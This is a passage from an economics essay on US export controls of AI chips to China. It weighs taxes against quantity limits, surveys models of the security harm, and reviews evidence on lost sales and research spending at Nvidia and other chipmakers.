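| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| 5 | 30 | 25 | 5 |

The company sells five batches, since a sixth would earn nothing, but the country does best with three. One standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm, or $5 billion a batch. The company would then make $1 billion on the third batch but lose $1 billion on the fourth, so it would stop at three. The other remedy is a limit of three batches. The national gain is $9 billion either way, but with the tax the government collects $15 billion that the company would keep under the limit.

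A tax and a quantity limit differ more in their effects when officials misjudge the market. If foreign demand suddenly grows, a tax lets more chips through, but a limit does not. A limit is therefore safer if the harm rises steeply beyond some quantity, for instance once a rival has enough compute to train a dangerous model. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which gives Washington another reason to use limits. The January 2026 rule contains a quantity limit, but bases it on American sales rather than on any estimate of harm.

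A total ban would be a mistake in this example because it would give up a gain of $9 billion. Even unrestricted sales would be better than a ban. If each batch did $7 billion of harm, unrestricted sales would cost the country $5 billion overall, so a ban would be better than that, but selling two batches would be better still. A ban would be ideal only if the harm exceeded $10 billion a batch. The externality is therefore an argument for some limit, and how strict it should be depends on the size of the harm.

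*Export Controls* (2020), by the trade economist Chad Bown, accepts that an export control can be the "first-best" policy when the export itself is the danger, because the control addresses the problem at its source. But the harm has no market price, because nobody buys or sells security. Economists have tried to work out what the harm consists of and how large it might be, and have reached quite different answers.

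### Harm as lost bargaining power

*Power and Resilience* (Kooi, 2024) examines how the harm can arise in bargaining between governments. Two countries dispute a prize, such as influence over a territory. They can fight over it or agree on a split, and because fighting would hurt both, both would prefer to agree. The country that would suffer less from a fight can hold out for a larger share, so resilience to conflict is valuable even if no conflict happens.

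As a made-up example, suppose the United States and China are dividing a prize worth 100. In a conflict, each would expect to win half of it, but the United States would lose 20 and China 30 from the fighting. That would leave them with 30 and 20, so an agreement saves 50. If they share the saving equally, the United States gets 55 and China 45. Now suppose that imported chips make China better able to endure a conflict, so that it would lose only 20. Both countries would then be left with 30 after a fight, and the United States would get only 50 from an agreement. The sale leaves the United States 5 worse off, and the exporter bears none of that loss. Kooi attributes this to a missing market for bargaining power, since no company earns anything by adding to its country's power or pays anything for reducing it. *Who Can Control Our Firms?* (Adão and Kooi, 2026) applies similar reasoning to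 foreign ownership, which private companies also choose without counting the effect on later bargaining between governments.

But Kooi's model gives only qualified support to a peacetime ban. A country can also weaken an adversary's position by taxing trade lightly in peace and heavily in conflict, so that the adversary has more to lose from a fight. Lutnick's wish to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology follows similar logic. But Kooi's example of dependence is Russian gas, which Germany had to keep buying. A data center can keep using its chips for years after deliveries stop, so selling chips would create this kind of leverage only if Chinese companies constantly needed new ones.

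Kooi also disagrees with the lesson that Smith drew from the Navigation Acts. If a country will need ships or chip factories in a war, it should subsidize them directly, because restricting trade to encourage them causes extra damage. Economists call this the targeting principle. In Kooi's simulation of a war over Taiwan that stops trade between the island and the United States, additional investment is more valuable in semiconductors than in any other American industry. That result supports subsidizing factories at home, but it does not justify limiting what American companies sell abroad.

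### Harm as a stronger foreign military

Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, study dual-use goods more directly. In their model, each country's defense department buys from the same producers as its households do, and a country's security depends on the ratio of its military to its rival's. An export tax makes the goods dearer, so the rival's military budget buys less. In the simplest version, the best tax, as a share of the price the foreign buyer pays, is

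tax share = (1 + R × s) ÷ ε

Here *s* is the share of the exports that goes to the foreign military, *R* is home military spending divided by foreign military spending, and ε is the percentage by which foreign purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The 1 in the formula reflects market power rather than security, because a country that dominates the supply of a product can profit by charging foreigners more for it, as a monopolist does. *R* appears because making the foreign military 1 percent smaller is worth as much as making the home military 1 percent larger, which would cost 1 percent of the home military budget.

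If a fifth of the exports goes to the foreign military, the home country spends three times as much on its own forces, and ε is 4, the best tax is (1 + 0.6) ÷ 4, or 40 percent. Without the security harm, it would be 25 percent. If foreign buyers can easily switch suppliers, so that ε is 8, the best tax falls to 20 percent. Easier substitution weakens the case for a limit because the exporter loses more sales for each bit of damage the tax does to the foreign military.

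A fuller version traces goods through supply chains. Alekseev and Lin suppose that, of every dollar China spends on American chips, about 20 cents goes to the Chinese military and about 10 cents comes back to the United States inside electronics. An export tax also raises prices for Americans who buy those electronics, which is a reason to keep it lower. Alekseev and Lin also explain how a ban can be a reasonable second-best policy. If a government can choose only between a ban and free trade, it should choose the ban once the ideal tax is high enough. In the batch example, this happens when the harm reaches $6 billion per batch, well below the level at which a ban becomes the ideal policy.

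Alekseev and Lin infer the value of security from what the United States already spends on it. They assume that the government spends on the military until the last tax dollar is worth as much there as it would be to a household. From the 2018 budget, they estimate that the United States values winning a conflict with China at 2.5 times its annual GDP, a figure that others can use to calculate when chip sales stop being worthwhile. The estimate depends heavily on how many existing weapons they count. With large stockpiles, another dollar of weapons hardly changes the odds of winning, so a government that still spends it must value victory highly. Counting only one year's military budget gives 36 percent of GDP, adding American stockpiles gives about 180 percent, and adding the budgets and stockpiles of allies gives 250 percent. Alekseev and Lin prefer the highest figure, partly because the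 security situation has deteriorated since 2018. Their method also assumes that Washington sets its military budget correctly, and if much of the budget is waste, the true value is lower.

Even with so much at stake, export taxes achieve fairly little in this model. The best American taxes on exports to China improve the military ratio by 1.7 percent and American welfare by 0.2 percent. If Beijing can raise taxes at home to protect its military budget, Chinese households absorb most of the loss, and the military ratio improves by only about 0.3 percent. Cooperation from American allies makes the policy far more effective, while smuggling through third countries cuts its effect by more than half. Direct support for the American defense industry has about five times the effect of trade policy.

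Those results may understate the importance of AI chips, because Alekseev and Lin measure only what a military buys, directly or as parts of other products. A military that buys no chips could still benefit from a model trained by a commercial company. They mention that Nvidia's chips may be a chokepoint for innovation but leave innovation for later research.

Their assumption that the risk of conflict is fixed could bias the results the other way. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that more trade significantly reduces the probability and intensity of conflicts between countries. In the model in *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025), trade affects how much war would cost and therefore how likely a dispute is to escalate. An exporter may therefore ignore a security benefit as well as a harm, and if the benefit were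 larger than the harm, the market would sell too little. This is more plausible for trade in general than for chips that an army could use.

### Harm as lost influence over other countries

A government could have reason to limit chip sales even if war were impossible. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Great Game*, model two dominant countries that trade with each other while competing for power over everyone else. Their example is American chip sales to China. The sales earn profits and may help the American industry grow, but Chinese companies use the chips to build AI that they sell worldwide. That gives other countries an alternative if Washington threatens to cut off American technology, which makes the threat less effective.

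A country might value access to both American and Chinese AI at 100, and access to Chinese AI alone at 70. Washington could then demand concessions worth up to 30 before the country would prefer to do without American technology. If a shortage of American chips made Chinese AI more expensive, the two values might fall to 98 and 60, and Washington could demand up to 38. The United States would gain overall as long as the shortage reduced American chipmakers' profits by less than 8. Nvidia would never choose to create this shortage, because it would bear the whole loss while the government received the concessions.

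In the same model, selling is better when other countries use American and Chinese AI for largely separate purposes, because weakening one then does little to make them need the other. The two powers do best in that case to accommodate each other and concentrate on profit. Containment is worthwhile when their products are close substitutes, and especially when American technology is the more attractive. Whether Washington should hold back chips therefore depends partly on how easily, for example, a Brazilian bank could replace an American AI model with a Chinese one.

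The model has a serious weakness when applied to this dispute. Clayton and colleagues assume that Chinese producers need a fixed amount of the American input for each unit they make, so these producers cannot replace an Nvidia chip with one from Huawei, however expensive the Nvidia chip becomes. The model therefore rules out the switch that critics of the controls worry about.

A national gain of this kind may also be a loss for the world. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a dominant country can add value by enforcing agreements that others could not, but it destroys value by distorting world trade in its own favor. It can also get its way more easily by pressuring companies than by pressuring their governments because, as *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) points out, private companies take less account than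 their own government does of the wider consequences of giving in. A data center operator in Malaysia that accepts American license terms thinks about its supply of chips and has little reason to consider whether it is making Malaysia easier to pressure.

### Why crippling a rival's chip industry can raise or lower American income

In all these models, the gain in security justifies the lost profit. Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, ask whether holding back a foreign industry could make a country richer even without any security benefit. They use "sabotage" to mean any measure designed to make foreign producers less productive, and they have in mind the American restrictions on China's chip industry. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in 2022 that export controls could become a strategic asset if they were "robust,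 durable, and comprehensive". How comprehensive the controls are also matters a great deal for income.

If a type of chip costs $100 to make abroad and $110 to make in the United States, Americans import it. If sabotage raises the foreign cost to $105, they still import it and pay $5 more. Production stays abroad, and the United States is poorer because the extra $5 only covers the cost of less efficient production and nobody receives it as a gain. With a tariff, the government collects the money, and foreign sellers often lower their prices to keep their customers. A large country can therefore gain from a small tariff, but in this model it cannot gain from a small amount of sabotage.

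Once the foreign cost rises above $110, American buyers switch to American factories. The buyers now pay $10 more than at the start, but the country imports less. In the model, trade has to balance, so American wages rise relative to foreign wages until the United States stops making some other goods in which it had only a slight advantage. Higher relative wages let Americans buy their remaining imports with less work. Economists call this an improvement in the terms of trade, the amount of imports a country gets for its exports.

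The reversal comes from the timing of the two effects. American buyers pay more as soon as the damage begins, but wages improve only after production moves. In the simplest version of the model, the net gain from complete sabotage for each dollar spent on the product is approximately

1 ÷ [(1 + θ)(1 − Φ)] − ln(home cost ÷ foreign cost)

The first part is the gain from higher wages. Φ is the share of American spending that goes to imports, which Liu and colleagues put at 7.7 percent, and θ, the trade elasticity, measures how strongly trade responds to costs. The second part is the loss from making the product in a less efficient place, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. If θ is 4, the wage gain is about 22 cents per dollar. For the $110 chip, the loss is about 10 cents, so the country gains 12 cents overall. If the American chip had cost $130, the loss would have been 26 cents, and sabotage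 would have left the country worse off. At this θ, sabotage helps the country only if the American cost is less than about 24 percent above the foreign one.

Real chips differ across countries, so production moves gradually. Liu and colleagues base their main calculation on the United States importing 57 percent of its chips and spending 0.5 percent of its total consumption on them. With θ at 2, their formula puts American income lower than before until about 40 of those 57 percentage points have moved to American factories. If all 57 move, income rises by about 0.19 percent. With θ at 4, the loss lasts until about 55 points have moved, and the greatest possible gain is about 0.02 percent. Helping foreign chipmakers become much more productive would also raise American income, by making chips cheaper.

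Sabotaging China alone probably cannot meet that demanding condition. The 57 percent includes chips from every foreign country, while Liu and colleagues put China's share of the world chip market at 22 percent. If Chinese factories closed, much of their business would go to Taiwan and South Korea instead of the United States. The model has only two countries, and the three economists list allied trading partners in their slides on the paper as something still to add. The actual restrictions have not been comprehensive either. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, cites reports that Chinese chipmakers suffered equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and low yields of usable chips. Those are signs of an industry that is damaged but still producing, which is the situation in which American income falls.

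The theory also applies to only part of American policy. It covers restrictions that make Chinese chip factories less productive, such as those on chipmaking equipment. Refusing to sell China a finished chip like Nvidia's H200 does not reduce the factories' productivity and may help them by removing a competitor.

### Substitution and retaliation

None of these models lets the rival respond by innovating. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static and leaves out learning, even though chipmakers learn a great deal by producing. They suggest that learning could be another reason for sabotage, since a country that takes over production also gains the experience. But if a cut-off gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, they gain that experience instead.

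In the example of the batches, the best policy was to refuse the fourth and fifth, giving up $6 billion of profit to avoid $10 billion of harm. Suppose Chinese companies respond by making half of the refused chips themselves, and that these do as much harm as American ones. Refusing both batches now prevents only $5 billion of harm, which is less than the profit given up. The government should then refuse only the fifth batch, which would earn $2 billion and add $2.5 billion of harm. If Chinese companies could replace every refused chip, no limit would be worth having. Evidence on how far the controls have spurred Chinese innovation is therefore as important to the theory as the size of the harm.

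Retaliation adds a cost that neither the exporter's accounts nor the basic formula includes. Liu and colleagues set it aside, but warn that a "sabotage war" might lead to an actual one. Alekseev and Lin compare the two countries' export taxes and find that China's would help its military position slightly more than America's would help its own, unless American allies join in. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, find that retaliation makes the trade losses from hostility grow over several months. They estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of bilateral trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. Other countries react as well, and Bown's *How export restrictions threaten economic security* (2025) gives fear of being cut off as one reason that governments now use subsidies and tariffs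 to move supply chains. An exporting country that frightens its customers may therefore lose sales of goods it never meant to restrict.

### When security is a cover

A government that can restrict trade by citing a harm nobody can measure will be tempted to misuse that power. In *Correlating Economic and National Security Under Intensifying Great Power Rivalry* (2025), Danny Quah, an economist in Singapore, asks what evidence could show whether national security is guiding good economic policy or giving cover to unsound practice. He does not assume that economic and security aims always conflict. Subsidies for a dual-use technology may help both industry and defense, while other measures improve security but damage industry.

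In Quah's model, a government with mild security worries uses only the measures that help both. As its worries grow, its policy stays the same until they reach a tipping point, when it suddenly adopts the damaging measures too. If two great powers each match the other's level of alarm, both can end up past the tipping point, poorer and no safer. Near that point, even slightly exaggerating a threat can have large effects, so an interest group that benefits from restrictions has much to gain from exaggeration. Quah's paper is a preliminary draft with an unfinished evidence section, and the tipping point remains a theoretical prediction.

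Security controls have expanded. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. Alekseev and Lin report that the European Union's customs list of dual-use goods also doubled, to about 1,200 categories, and included items as ordinary as refrigerators. But this growth alone does not settle Quah's question, because a government facing a more dangerous world would also extend its controls to goods with fewer military uses, as Alekseev and Lin's theory predicts.

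A security measure can be judged by who gains from it and whether it reduces the harm from sensitive sales. Bown warned in 2020 that governments could misuse export controls to take wealth from other countries, including allies. *National Security and the New Command Economy* (Eichensehr and Deeks, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has cited national security to acquire a stake in Intel and to demand a share of the money from chip sales to China. Such a payment reduces the harm only if it reduces the number of dangerous sales. The January 2026 rule directly targets the harm by banning sales to military users. Its requirement that sales to China not delay American orders also protects American cloud companies from competition for scarce chips. BIS can call that protection a security measure only if it believes that these companies' lead in AI is itself a matter of national security.

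## What lost sales cost American chipmakers

Economic models of export limits usually count a refused sale as one company's lost profit. Chipmakers and their supporters say the cost is larger, because lost sales eventually weaken the technology that the limits protect. They argue that lower revenue leaves less money for research, which leads to weaker chips and a smaller American lead over China.

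Designing an advanced chip costs the same however many the company sells. If a design costs $4 billion and each chip then costs $5,000 to make, a company that sells a million chips has to charge $9,000 each to break even. If it sells only half a million, it has to charge $13,000 or spend less on the next design. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, has warned about this for years. Its *Export Controls Shrink Global Markets US Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) predicted that losing foreign markets could end in "the demise of advanced U.S. firms". *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes a similar worst case, a "death spiral" in which each fall in revenue cuts research and so causes the next fall.

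### What happened to suppliers of blacklisted companies

The best evidence on the first link, from lost sales to lower revenue, comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024, revised 2025), Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied what happens to an American company when BIS blacklists one of its Chinese customers. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese companies and institutions to the Entity List and two similar lists, then used a database of suppliers and customers to identify the affected American suppliers. They compared each one with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customers. Both groups faced the same tariffs and business cycle, so a gap that opened after a listing probably came from the listing.

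Across 250 cases between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers, the supplier's shares lost an average of 2.5 percent in the 20 days after a listing, beyond what general market movements would explain. That came to $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all of them together. The $130 billion is a fall in market value spread over a dozen years of listings, not an annual loss of sales.

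The affected suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6 percent relative to similar firms, and their employment fell by 6.6 percent. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level, and banks gave them smaller loans at higher interest rates. But their capital spending, such as on buildings and machines, did not fall significantly, which Crosignani and colleagues interpret as a sign that the companies' long-term opportunities had not changed much. They did not measure research spending, so their results don't show whether the lost revenue led to less research.

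Revenue fell partly because suppliers cut more business with China than the law required. After a listing, they ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and formed at least 60 percent fewer new ones. They may have feared that an unlisted customer would resell to a listed one, or that BIS would list it next. Over the next three years, they did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

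The four economists left out 17 suppliers whose shares were hurt more by a later listing than by the first, reasoning that the first listing mattered little to their business. Leaving them out may make the effects on revenue and jobs look somewhat larger than they were. The economists report that including these suppliers gives similar but less precise results.

The larger problem is that other writers have used the study to measure the effect of chip export controls. It measures the effect of blacklisting particular buyers, whereas the AI chip rules set performance thresholds that apply to every buyer in China. The accounts it uses end in 2022, so they cover almost nothing after the October 2022 rule. CSIS nevertheless presents the 2.5 percent fall and the $130 billion as the market's reaction to that rule. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, by the law professors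 Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), attributes a loss of more than $150 billion to "export controls on chips", although the revised figure is lower and the suppliers came from many industries.

A threshold could cost a company more than having a customer blacklisted by BIS, because it closes a whole country to the product. It could also cost less, because the company can redesign the product to fall below the threshold, whereas a redesign wouldn't let it sell to a blacklisted customer.

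Evidence from Russia suggests that the retreat from unlisted customers was not unique to China. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, the Census Bureau economists Emek Basker and Fariha Kamal examined the limits that Washington placed on exports to Russia in 2014. The affected American companies became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, as Washington intended. They also exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Losing a market can therefore reduce sales that the rule doesn't restrict, perhaps because a company spreads the cost of exporting over all its foreign sales. But Russia was a minor customer for American technology and China is one of the largest, so the size of the Russian effect is weak evidence for the size of the effect on chipmakers.

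### What Nvidia and AMD lost

Nvidia's annual reports show how different a threshold can be from a blacklisting. Their figures for sales to China include gaming chips and other products as well as AI chips.

| Year ending in January | Revenue ($bn) | Sales to China and Hong Kong ($bn) | Research spending ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 17.1 | 12.9 |

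The first chip rule took effect in October 2022, near the end of the first of these years. Over the next two years, Nvidia's sales to China almost tripled because the chips it made specially for China stayed within the limits. China's share of its revenue fell from 21 percent to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew even faster. Nvidia would probably have sold more to China if it could have offered its best chips, but the controls of 2022 and 2023 did not cause the fall in revenue that begins the chain.

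In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and parts it had already bought or promised to buy, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a forecast that the restrictions would "slice off $8 billion in sales" the following quarter. AMD, whose MI308 chip for China came under the same restriction, took a charge of about $800 million and expected to lose $1.5 billion of sales in 2025, about 6 percent of its 2024 revenue. It later recovered part of the charge when it sold some of the chips under license.

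These charges came more from the sudden change in the rules than from the rules themselves. Nvidia had stocked up on the H20, and few customers outside China wanted a chip with so little processing power. If Washington had set a lower threshold in 2023, Nvidia would have lost the sales but would not have been left with the stock.

Nvidia's H20 sales to China did not recover after the administration allowed them again in July 2025. The company's data-center chip sales to China were essentially zero in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Huang said in October that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reports that the company's total data-center revenue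 that quarter was 66 percent higher than a year earlier.

The H200 brought back only a little revenue. By late August 2026 Nvidia had shipped the first ones to China but still forecast no data-center revenue from the country (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In the quarter to October 25, before the shipments stopped, Nvidia's sales in China were $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue.

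Huang's best-known figure for the loss is much larger. In May 2025 he told investors that "the $50 billion China market" was effectively closed to American industry, and he later described the figure as Nvidia's opportunity in China that year if it could offer competitive products. It is therefore an estimate of what Nvidia might have sold without controls, and it is about three times Nvidia's highest annual sales to China. The estimate isn't absurd, since Chinese internet companies were spending heavily on AI and could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but Huang was lobbying for access to the market when he gave it.

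The estimate also assumes that Beijing would let the chips in. The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* reports that in 2026 Beijing kept about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, even though Chinese companies needed more compute. Chinese policy therefore explains some of Nvidia's missing revenue. Critics of the controls answer that Washington provoked that policy by showing it could cut China off. If they are right, American rules also caused some of those losses, but lifting the rules would not quickly recover them.

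Retaliation also causes lost sales, and attributing losses to it is just as hard. In May 2023 China banned the American memory maker Micron from important infrastructure, and CSIS says this probably contributed to a 49 percent fall in Micron's revenue that year. The ban cannot have contributed much, because Micron's financial year ended in August, barely three months later, and memory prices had collapsed worldwide.

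### Whether lower revenue means less research

The most widely quoted estimate for the second link, from revenue to research, comes from a model. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025, calculates what would happen if American companies could sell no chips to China at all. They had sold about $77 billion worth there in 2024, out of worldwide sales of $318 billion. The American industry spent 17.7 percent of its revenue on research, so the model multiplies the lost sales by that percentage:

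$77 billion × 17.7% ≈ $14 billion

The industry spent $56.2 billion on research in 2024, so the first-year loss would be about 24 percent of research spending. The model assumes that research spending is always the same fraction of revenue, so losing China's 24 percent share of American chip sales would reduce research spending by the same percentage. The calculation estimates the loss under that assumption but is not evidence for it.

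ITIF acknowledges that full decoupling is hypothetical and that actual controls are much narrower. The $77 billion includes memory chips, sensors and the simple analog chips found in cars and appliances, most of which an American company can sell to China without a license. Logic chips, which include AI processors and many ordinary ones, make up only $26 billion. In the model's milder scenarios, research spending would fall by about $3 billion if American companies lost a quarter of their Chinese sales, and by about $1 billion if they lost a tenth, which is ITIF's guess for a policy of blacklisting particular buyers.

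Companies' research budgets have not followed the prediction so far. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher examined the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks, using transcripts of their investor calls to identify which ones the October 2022 controls had affected. The affected companies spent 68 percent more on research in the two years after the controls than in the two years before, while the unaffected companies spent 27 percent more. He did the same analysis for the 2019 blacklisting of Huawei and found that research spending rose afterward by about 30 percent in both groups. He found no manager who reported that either set of controls had reduced innovation.

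The 68 percent rise in research spending does not mean that controls encourage research. As Schumacher notes, Washington restricted AI chips and the machines for making them because they were valuable, and the companies that sell them were about to enter the biggest boom in the industry's history. The comparison also covers only companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it omits any that had shrunk and dropped out by then. The finding rules out a simple version of the chain, in which research spending at the affected companies falls below its earlier level, but it cannot show whether spending would have risen by, say, 80 percent without the controls.

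*The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity*, an undergraduate thesis by Compton (2026), compares affected and unaffected companies and finds no significant effect of the 2022 controls on research spending or on holdings of patents and similar assets. The finding deserves only a little weight, because the sample is small and could easily miss a moderate effect.

Nvidia's spending suggests that the fixed percentage in the ITIF model is wrong for the company with the most at stake. Research took 27 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2023 and 10 percent two years later, because revenue grew nearly fivefold while research spending less than doubled. The trend continued between the quarter to October 2025 and the quarter to October 2026, when revenue rose by $58.8 billion and operating expenses rose by $3.4 billion, or about 6 cents for each extra dollar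 of revenue. Research made up about four-fifths of those expenses in the earlier quarter. If the same ratio applied to Huang's $50 billion, Nvidia would have about $3 billion a year less to spend on research and administration together. At ITIF's ratio, research spending alone would fall by almost $9 billion. A ratio from a boom may not hold in a slump, but it is hard to see why revenue from China would have supported more research than the same amount of revenue from American customers.

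Nvidia is also not short of cash. In the latest quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, three times its operating expenses. If it lost its Chinese profit, Nvidia would probably cut buybacks before it cancelled a research project that it expected to pay off. Smaller chipmakers have less room to absorb losses this way. Bloomfield and Gordon report that companies headquartered in China accounted for almost half of Qualcomm's sales in 2025, so a broad ban on phone chips could affect Qualcomm much as ITIF describes.

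There is little evidence of harm at the last two links, from research to products and from products to the American lead. The first chips of Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of production shipments. But engineers design chips years before they ship, so products on sale in 2026 reflect research decisions that Nvidia mostly made before the H20 ban. Any effect on the lead would also depend on how much foreign competitors gained. In ITIF's model, Chinese chipmakers would gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion that American companies would lose, and South Korean chipmakers would gain $21 billion.

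### When every chip has another buyer

An export control may not cost Nvidia a sale, because another buyer may take the chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China. Since 2023, demand for advanced chips from cloud companies and AI developers has often exceeded what TSMC and the memory makers could produce. If Nvidia sells its entire output anyway, an export control affects who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia sells.

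Suppose Nvidia can make a million chips a year. If Chinese companies can bid for them, the price is $33,000 and 200,000 of the chips go to China. If they can't, the price is $30,000 and other customers buy all one million. China would have paid $6.6 billion, but Nvidia's total revenue falls by only $3 billion, from $33 billion to $30 billion. If the other customers are American, they save $2.4 billion of that $3 billion, because they pay $3,000 less for each of the 800,000 chips they would have bought anyway. The United States gives up $6.6 billion from China but keeps 200,000 chips that American buyers value at $30,000 or more each, so its net loss is at most $0.6 billion.

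If Nvidia had spare capacity, it would instead make 200,000 fewer chips and lose nearly the full $6.6 billion, less whatever it saved on manufacturing. The cost of an export control can therefore vary about tenfold, depending on how tight supply is.

Nvidia's forecasts suggest that supply is now very tight. After BIS restricted overseas data centers that serve Chinese customers in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue the following year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Kress told investors that the rule would not affect total revenue because customers were already waiting for Vera Rubin and other advanced chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress had a reason to reassure investors the day after bad news, but Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that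 Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, up 12 percent, while assuming no data-center compute revenue from China.

The US government's January 2026 export rules include a condition that protects American orders from delay. This condition would be unnecessary if exporters always had spare capacity, so the government evidently considers a shortage possible.

However, the objection does not apply to chips that Nvidia has already built for China and nobody else wants, which is why the H20 ban caused such a large charge. It applies only partly to the H200, which uses scarce high-bandwidth memory that could have gone into another chip, because an American cloud company waiting for Vera Rubin might not accept an older chip instead. AMD has a harder time than Nvidia finding other buyers because it has fewer customers for AI chips. The objection also depends on a shortage,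 and shortages in the chip industry have always ended, often in a glut.

### Whether the size of the market still matters for research

Bloomfield and Gordon accept that losing a market may not affect output in the short run if factories are full, but argue that the sales still matter for long-term planning, which determines research. A company deciding today whether to develop a chip for 2030 considers how many it could sell that year, when the present shortage may be over. On this view, lost sales harm research by reducing its expected reward, so the harm can occur even at a company with plenty of cash.

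Suppose a research project costs $3 billion and would bring in extra sales worth 2 percent of the world market, half of which would be profit. In a market of $330 billion, the project earns $3.3 billion and is worth doing. If the company can no longer sell to China, which accounts for $50 billion of that market, the project earns $2.8 billion and the company drops it. A project that would have earned $6 billion goes ahead either way. A smaller market eliminates the projects that were only just worthwhile, and the damage depends on how many of those there are.

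Bloomfield and Gordon call export controls a tax on research, but argue that the tax hardly existed in the Cold War because Washington paid for so much research itself. The federal government provided 65 percent of American research money in 1960 and 19 percent in 2024, while the share from businesses rose from 33 to 75 percent. The government was also the semiconductor industry's only customer in its early years. A company that could not sell to Moscow lost little and had good reason not to annoy its main buyer. Nvidia reports no revenue from federal prime contracts, although it may have some that is classified. Bloomfield and Gordon would offset the tax with research credits for the affected companies.

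Critics of the export controls also object to how often the rules change. Companies find it harder to plan for a market that closes and reopens within months, as the H20's did in 2025, than for one that stays closed. Such changes discourage investment in products for China without reliably denying China the chips.

Research on other industries supports the claim that bigger markets encourage invention. In *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues studied French manufacturers whose foreign markets grew for reasons outside their control. These companies later filed more patents, and nearly all the increase came from the companies that were already the most productive. Nvidia would surely belong in that group. The extra patents appeared three to five years after demand rose, so a two-year comparison like Schumacher's would miss much of the effect.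 If the same delay applies to the October 2022 controls, any loss of invention would have begun to show only in late 2025.

Applying this result to AI chips is open to doubt for two reasons. First, Bloomfield and Gordon infer the effect of losing a market from the effect of gaining one, writing that "it's natural to think that the flip side holds". It probably does, but companies may be slower to dismiss a skilled research team than to hire one. Second, Nvidia's market has not shrunk, because the rest of it has grown many times over even as the company lost a large customer. Each further loss matters less to a company whose most promising projects already return several times their cost.

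The dispute is largely about whether production would be higher if China were open. Capacity is fixed this quarter, but it can still change by 2028. At the end of October 2026, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Multiyear contracts for memory account for most of the latest increase. These commitments support Bloomfield and Gordon's point that supply responds to the sales a company expects. Nvidia was leaving China out of its forecasts at the time, so they also show that demand elsewhere has been enough to justify expansion on that scale.

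If Nvidia would have ordered still more memory with China open, and the memory makers could have supplied it, then the controls are reducing the number of chips that exist, including some that Americans would eventually have bought. If the memory makers were already expanding as fast as they could, the controls affect only who gets the chips. One way to tell which is true is to see whether Nvidia's purchase commitments change when its access to China does. The November 2026 rule offers a test because it threatened a large block of demand on a known date. If Nvidia's commitments for 2028 keep growing as fast as before, that would support the capacity objection.

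A useful test of whether lost sales hurt research would compare companies that have gained equally from the AI boom but depend on China to different degrees, over at least five years from 2022. If the more dependent companies fell behind in research, it would be hard to explain by anything but the lost market. Few such companies exist, so any result will be uncertain. For now, the evidence supports the capacity objection for Nvidia's present revenue. An effect on its research is plausible but probably small compared with the growth in its budget.

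A slump in AI spending would change that judgment. Nvidia would have unsold chips and still have to pay for the supplies it had committed to buy, so each blocked sale to China would cost it nearly the full price. The government can restrict sales most easily during a shortage, when the cost is lowest, but the restrictions may still be in force after the shortage ends.

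## How far fewer chips slow Chinese AI

The controls are worth the lost profit only if the chips China does not get would have done real harm. Supporters argue that this harm would occur in steps. More chips provide more compute, which lets a developer train better models and run more copies of them at once. These gains then add to a country's military strength, its ability to break into computer networks, and its economic output. The controls improve American security only if every step in this argument is correct, and the evidence for the early steps is much better than for the last one.

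### From chips to power

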